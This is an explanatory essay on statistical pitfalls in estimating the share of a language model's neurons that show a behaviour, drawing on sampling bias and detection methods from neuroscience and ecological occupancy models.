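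The interval accounts only for the random draw of neurons, but the text is also a sample. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) show how much the text can matter in the search for circuits, which are sets of connections that perform a task together. They repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. Of the connections that appeared in at least one circuit of a pair, an average of only 56% appeared in both. They tentatively suggest 80% as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. A prevalence may well be more stable than a circuit, because changes in individual neurons' labels can cancel out. To test this, the researcher can have the judges relabel 100 of the neurons using fresh text and report how many labels change in each direction.

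### Questions to ask about someone else's percentage

Suppose a paper says only that "20% of the model's neurons fire on code". A reader can check a good deal of that claim with the following questions:

1. **What are the two numbers behind the percentage?** If the paper doesn't give the number of positives and the number it divided by, it may have left out dead, undecided or absent neurons.
2. **Could every neuron in the model have been drawn?** If the researchers chose the neurons for strong activations, or took them from a list of interesting ones, the 20% describes only that list.
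3. **How many neurons did someone examine?** For a simple random sample of $n$, the margin of error is at most about $1/\sqrt n$. That is 13 points for 60 neurons and 5 points for 400.
4. **Did some layers supply more than their share of the sample?** If so, look for a weighted estimate. The invented study has a raw share of 20% and a weighted one of 15%.
5. **How often do the judges say "yes" to a neuron that lacks the behaviour?** A reported 5% is compatible with a true prevalence of zero if the false-positive rate is 5%.
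6. **Why did the inspection stop when it did?** A study that stopped at a striking result needs a different calculation from one with a fixed sample size.
7. **How many other behaviours did the researchers look for?** The most common of 20 behaviours, or the only one with a significant difference, needs a correction or a fresh sample.
8. **What percentage does the same procedure give for a randomised copy of the model?** If 18% of the neurons in an untrained copy also pass the test, training explains little of the 20%.

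## How neuroscience and ecology estimate similar proportions

When a judge sees no sign of a behaviour in a neuron, the behaviour may be absent, or the text may never have triggered it. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain cells that rarely respond, and ecologists with animals that hide. Below, "cell" means a neuron in a brain, and "neuron" still means a coordinate in a model's MLP.

### How electrodes favour active cells

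A brain cell sends signals as brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode in the tissue picks up spikes from nearby cells, and software sorts them by shape into groups called "units", each ideally from one cell. A cell that never spikes during the recording goes undetected, so researchers can't count it as unresponsive.

According to *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*, about 100 cells should be close enough to a single electrode for it to detect them, but recordings generally identify fewer than ten. Tissue damage, the probe blocking signals, and cells that hardly ever fire may each account for some of the shortfall. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, a review, mentions a suggestion that over 90% of cells in the cortex are silent. It also explains that the usual recording method made the bias toward active cells worse, because experimenters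 slowly pushed an electrode through the cortex in search of spikes and so found cells that fire vigorously.

In slides on V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, the neuroscientist Olshausen puts biased sampling first among five problems with the current view. The effect on a percentage can be large. Suppose 30% of the cells in a region respond to pictures, and an electrode detects 60% of those cells but only 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 cells it finds 180 responsive ones and 70 unresponsive ones, so 72% appear responsive. If $d_1$ and $d_0$ are the two detection rates, the apparent share $\hat p$ is related to the true share $p$ by

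$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\frac{d_1}{d_0}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Weighting would correct this if anyone knew the detection rates, but it is hard to measure how often a method misses cells.

The bias is sometimes less damaging. *A method to estimate the number of neurons supporting visual orientation discrimination* relies on an older finding that about 75% of cells in some layers of V1 are sharply tuned to the angle of a line. It notes that electrodes may have inflated this figure, but reports a consistent figure from arrays of electrodes implanted long-term. This suggests that hunting for active cells didn't inflate the figure much, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of missing silent cells, which implanted arrays can't detect either.

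### One brain area, two instruments

The Allen Institute surveyed the visual cortex of mice without choosing cells for their responses. According to *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*, much of the earlier work had used stimuli that researchers tuned by hand to individual cells. The survey instead used a standard set of stimuli and recorded over 63,000 cells by calcium imaging. In this method, cells carry a protein that glows more brightly when they spike, and a microscope shows every cell in view that carries the protein, including the quiet ones.

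Only about 10% of the imaged cells responded reliably to all four types of stimulus: moving stripes, still stripes, photographs and films. The largest class responded reliably to none of them. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging* (Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021) applied the same classification to the institute's electrode recordings of 11,030 units in mice that saw the same stimuli. About 40% of the units responded reliably to all four types, and the class that responded to none was empty.

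Siegle and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Matching the depth of the cells, or the time the mice spent running, hardly changed the results. Simulating how the electrode data would have looked under the microscope didn't reduce the share of responsive units either. The results from the two methods became more alike when they kept only the most active imaged cells (between 7% and 39% of them, depending on the area), or only the electrode units with no detectable contamination. Contamination means that the software assigns one cell's spikes to a neighbour, which can make an unresponsive cell look responsive.

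Assuming the electrodes detected cells within 50 micrometres, their yield implied a density of about 42,000 cells per cubic millimetre, whereas the known density is about 90,000. Even if every missed cell was unresponsive, including them would lower the 40% only to about 19%, still nearly twice the imaging figure. Missed cells therefore probably don't explain the whole difference, which fits Siegle and colleagues' view that contamination also matters.

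Imaging also misses spikes. In test recordings that used both methods on the same cells, it detected no event in about 75% of the tenth-of-a-second intervals that contained spikes. The simulation suggests that this didn't much affect the share of responsive cells, but the 10% is still an estimate from one instrument and may differ from the true share.

Siegle and colleagues could make the two classifications look very similar by raising the threshold for a reliable response from 25% to 40% of trials for the electrode data alone. This adjustment helps in comparing which stimuli the cells prefer, but it can't establish how many cells respond, because one could just as well match the results by lowering the threshold for the imaging data instead.

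A cell that doesn't respond to four types of stimulus may still respond to others. Saak Ovsepian has argued that the great majority of cells in the intact brain are permanently silent. In the blog post *Silent Neurons*, Neuroskeptic (2019) was unconvinced by the evidence, which consists of studies where only a minority of cells fired under the conditions tested. Similarly, a language model neuron that seems dead because it never activated on the sampled text might activate on other text.

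### Estimating a share from rare responses

Some cells in the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain involved in memory, respond to different pictures of one celebrity but to none of 100 other pictures. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues asked how many cells respond to a given picture. They used recordings of 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures, and most pictures activated none of the units.

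The estimate is possible because every pairing of a unit with a picture is a trial. An average session has $42\times 88=3{,}696$ pairs, so if a cell responds to 0.54% of pictures, researchers can expect about 20 responses. Waydo and colleagues began by treating every response rate $a$ between 0% and 100% as equally likely. If one unit responds to $s$ of $S$ pictures, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

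$$f(a)=(S+1)\binom{S}{s}a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}$$

For a unit that responds to none of 100 pictures, the average of this distribution is about 1%. Two such units each give 1% when analysed separately, but together they are evidence for a rate nearer 0.5%. Waydo and colleagues therefore calculated one curve for each session, based on how many units responded at all and how many pictures drew a response, and averaged the 34 curves.

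The researchers counted a response if the firing rate rose more than five standard deviations above its usual level, with at least two spikes. The average response rate was 0.54% with this threshold and 1.2% with a threshold of three standard deviations. They concluded that the true rate is most likely between 0.2% and 1%. With roughly a billion cells in the region, a rate of 0.54% means that about 5 million respond to a typical picture. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each cell responds to between 50 and 150 of them. A cell that responds to one celebrity among 88 pictures may seem specific to that person only because the researchers showed so few pictures. Similarly, a language model's neuron may seem to fire on a single subject only because it was tested on a small body of text.

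The calculation assumes that all cells have the same response rate, which the data give some reason to doubt. At a rate of 0.54%, an average session should have 15.9 units that respond to at least one picture, but the recordings had 7.9. The number of pictures that drew a response was much closer to the prediction, at 16.4 against 17.9. Waydo and colleagues consider the overall agreement very good and point out that sessions varied in size. But uneven response rates would produce the same pattern. If a fifth of the cells each responded to 2.7% of pictures and the rest to none, the average rate would still be 0.54%, and a session would have about 7.6 responsive units and 18 pictures that drew a response. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) proposes a similar division, in which the vast majority of cells are almost silent. The average rate may therefore be about right even if hardly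 any cells respond at that rate.

Waydo and colleagues also considered which cells belong in the denominator. Some of the unresponsive units may not be involved in recognising objects, and leaving out half of them raises the estimate from 0.54% to 0.9%. Counting undetected cells could lower it much more. In one part of the hippocampus, 120 to 140 cells lie within range of a tetrode (a bundle of four wires), but researchers typically identify only one to five cells per electrode. If they identify 3 of 130 and the other 127 respond to no pictures, the rate falls to about 0.012%, and the estimate of 5 million cells falls to 125,000. The patients also saw pictures of familiar people and places, which may draw more responses than unfamiliar ones. Because of the undetected cells and the familiar pictures, Waydo and colleagues describe their result as an upper bound.

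### Counting cells in a known fraction of the tissue

A researcher who wants a count that doesn't depend on spikes can stain the tissue and look at it under a microscope. Nobody has a list of the cells to sample from, so the *optical fractionator* samples the tissue instead. The researcher cuts the region into slices, takes every tenth slice from a random start, and places small counting frames at regular intervals on each. Within a frame, the researcher counts cells through only part of the slice's thickness. If $f_s$, $f_a$ and $f_t$ are the fractions of the slices, area and thickness examined, and $Q$ is the number of cells counted, the estimated total is

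$$N=\frac{1}{f_s}\cdot\frac{1}{f_a}\cdot\frac{1}{f_t}\cdot Q$$

If the researcher examines a tenth of the slices, a tenth of their area and half their thickness, the sample covers 1/200 of the region, the example fraction in *Using the Optical Fractionator to Estimate Total Cell Numbers*. A count of 500 cells is then multiplied by 200 to estimate that the region contains 100,000. This is Horvitz and Thompson's method with the same inclusion probability for every cell.

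The method works only if each cell has one chance of being counted. *Total Number Is Important* explains that counts from single slices favour large cells. Suppose 20% of cells are twice as tall as the others. They appear in twice as many thin slices, so they make up 33% of the cells a researcher sees. With the *disector*, a remedy Sterio published in 1984, the researcher counts a cell only where its top appears. Every cell has only one top, so it is counted once, whatever its size. Similarly, picking neurons from random passages of text favours those that fire often.

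To estimate the share of cells with some property, researchers can count both the cells that have it and all the cells in the same frames, so that the sampling fraction cancels. Rare cells need a different approach. *Dose-Related Reduction in Hippocampal Neuronal Populations in Fetal Alcohol Exposed Vervet Monkeys* used the standard method for ordinary cells but not for cells with the marker DCX, which were scarce and unevenly spread. For those, the researchers counted every marked cell in each sampled slice and divided the total only by the fraction of slices sampled. Counting every marked cell yields more positives, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty from examining only some slices. Similarly, labelling more neurons in the same three layers of a language model doesn't remove the uncertainty from leaving out the other layers.

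A model's designers already know how many neurons it has, so interpretability researchers don't need the fractionator to find a total.

### Separating absence from non-detection

Ecologists often want to know what share of sites a species occupies, but an observer may see no toads at a pond that has some. By visiting each site more than once, they can estimate how many occupied sites they missed. *Unraveling fine-scale habitat use for secretive species*, a study of toads, uses an *occupancy model*, which treats occupancy and detection separately. Site $i$ is occupied ($z_i=1$) with probability $\psi$ and is otherwise empty ($z_i=0$). On visit $j$, the observer detects the species with probability $z_i\,p$, which is zero at an empty site.

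Suppose toads live at 250 of 1,000 ponds, and a visitor to an occupied pond has a 60% chance of finding them. After two visits to every pond, the expected results are:

- toads on both visits at $250\times 0.6^2=90$ ponds
- toads on one visit at $250\times 2\times 0.6\times 0.4=120$ ponds
- no toads at $750+250\times 0.4^2=790$ ponds

The observers have found toads at only 210 ponds, or 21%, although the true share is 25%. But they can work out the detection rate from the ponds where they found toads. If $n_2$ ponds had toads on both visits and $n_1$ on one,

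$$\hat p=\frac{2n_2}{2n_2+n_1}=\frac{180}{300}=60\%$$

Two visits therefore reveal $1-0.4^2=84\%$ of the occupied ponds, and dividing 21% by 84% gives an estimated occupancy of 25%. Each of the 790 ponds without a sighting still has about a 5% chance of being occupied, which accounts for the 40 occupied ponds that the visits missed.

The sites often form a finite list, as a model's neurons do, though the list of sites is shorter. *Unraveling abundance from occurrence* applied the occupancy model of MacKenzie and colleagues to an endangered rodent, in plots divided into 32 or 64 sampled subplots. It estimated the share of those particular subplots that were occupied, rather than the probability that a typical subplot was occupied, because a finite list requires the finite population correction.

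The basic model assumes that the species doesn't come or go between visits, that nobody reports one that isn't there, and that detection is equally likely at all occupied sites. *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* shows how badly the last assumption can fail. It compares a landscape where birds occupy 50% of sites and detection is always 80% likely with one where they occupy 80% of sites, but detection is close to certain at some and close to impossible at others. After two visits, the two landscapes have almost the same expected results. With detection averaging 50% in the second landscape, one version of the comparison works out as follows:

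| Visits with a detection | 50% occupied, even detection | 80% occupied, uneven detection |
|---|---|---|
| Two visits: none | 52% of sites | 52% |
| Two visits: one | 16% | 16% |
| Two visits: both | 32% | 32% |
| Three visits: none | 50% | 48% |
| Three visits: one | 5% | 12% |
| Three visits: two | 19% | 12% |
| Three visits: all | 26% | 28% |

After two visits, the basic model would estimate 50% in both cases. A third visit begins to distinguish the two cases, so it may be better to survey fewer sites more often.

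### Text samples as visits

A researcher can apply this method to a model by treating each neuron as a site and each sample of text as a visit. Suppose the researcher draws 1,000 neurons from the shuffled list and tests whether each responds to Finnish in two separate samples of text. If 90 respond in both samples and 120 in only one, the calculation used for the ponds gives an estimate that 25% respond to Finnish, although only 21% did so in at least one sample.

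The second sample must be new text. Running the same passages through the same model gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, so it adds no information about the neuron. If a computer can apply the test, processing more text is easier than fitting an occupancy model. If each sample has a 60% chance of detecting a responsive neuron, ten samples would miss about one such neuron in 10,000. An occupancy model is more useful when a person has to judge each sample and can't judge as many as ten.

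*iDNA from terrestrial haematophagous leeches as a wildlife surveying and monitoring tool* points out that the chance of detection can have several parts. For example, to detect a bird by its song, the bird has to sing and the observer has to hear it. For a neuron, the trigger has to occur in the text and the judge has to recognise the pattern. If the chances of these are 75% and 80%, the overall chance of detection is 60%. More text raises only the first chance. If the judge can't recognise Finnish, it will miss neurons that respond to Finnish in every sample, and agreement between samples will be misleading.

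The model also requires a behaviour that a single detection can establish. One sample can show that a neuron fires strongly on some Finnish text, but not that it fires mainly on program code, because a second sample might show that it fires mostly on something else. If two samples disagree about whether a neuron fires mainly on code, it may be a borderline case, and counting it as positive whenever either sample meets the criterion would make the rule more lenient.

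False positives are particularly harmful here because the calculation counts each one as evidence that the judges are missing neurons. If judges wrongly say yes to 2% of the neurons without the behaviour in each sample, about 30 more neurons get one positive label. The estimated detection rate then falls to 55%, and the estimated prevalence rises from 25% to 30%. The basic occupancy model doesn't correct for false positives, although the label-error corrections for a single round of judging do.

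Repeated sampling can't reveal a neuron whose trigger never occurs in the corpus (the text being sampled). Suppose that, besides the 250 neurons above, another 100 respond to Finnish dialects that the corpus doesn't contain. The true share is then 35%, but the counts are still 90, 120 and 790, and the estimate is still 25%. The occupancy model can't distinguish a neuron that has no chance of being detected from one that lacks the behaviour. The researcher has to limit the claim to the corpus or find text in those dialects.

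### What carries over to language models

Interpretability researchers have a large advantage in sampling. Even a dead neuron has a layer and a position, so a random sample can include it, whereas a silent brain cell may be missing from the data altogether. Reading a rarely active neuron takes no more work than reading a frequently active one, and no landowner can refuse access, as happens in river surveys. If a study of an open model overrepresents active neurons, the cause is the researcher's choices or an incomplete database. Researchers can also read each neuron's activation separately, so when a neuron fires on several unrelated subjects, this is not a recording error like one brain cell's spikes ending up in a neighbour's record.

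Exact repetition helps with a different problem, disagreement between judges. Two judges can label identical activations, so any difference in their labels comes from the judges or the rule. In a living brain, a cell can respond to a picture on one trial and not on the next, which is why the Allen Institute's researchers needed a threshold for how often a cell must respond. Interpretability researchers can also write any text they like to test a suspected trigger, but finding a strong trigger for one neuron doesn't show how common such neurons are. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* makes this point about sounds tuned to excite a single cell, which reveal little about how the whole population represents them.

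Detection is still a problem in a language model, because we can list every neuron without knowing everything that triggers it. The estimate also still depends on a judgement about what counts as a response. Waydo and colleagues' estimate more than doubled when they lowered the response threshold on the same recordings, and the cutoff for when a model's neuron "fires" can matter just as much.

Researchers in all three fields also have to choose what to count. In the rodent study, a subplot covers 0.0156 hectares, so a one-hectare plot has room for 64. If the animals use only one subplot, the plot counts as occupied, but only 1.6% of its subplots do. Counting each gated neuron as two units, one per sign, can also change a percentage, but by a factor of two at most.
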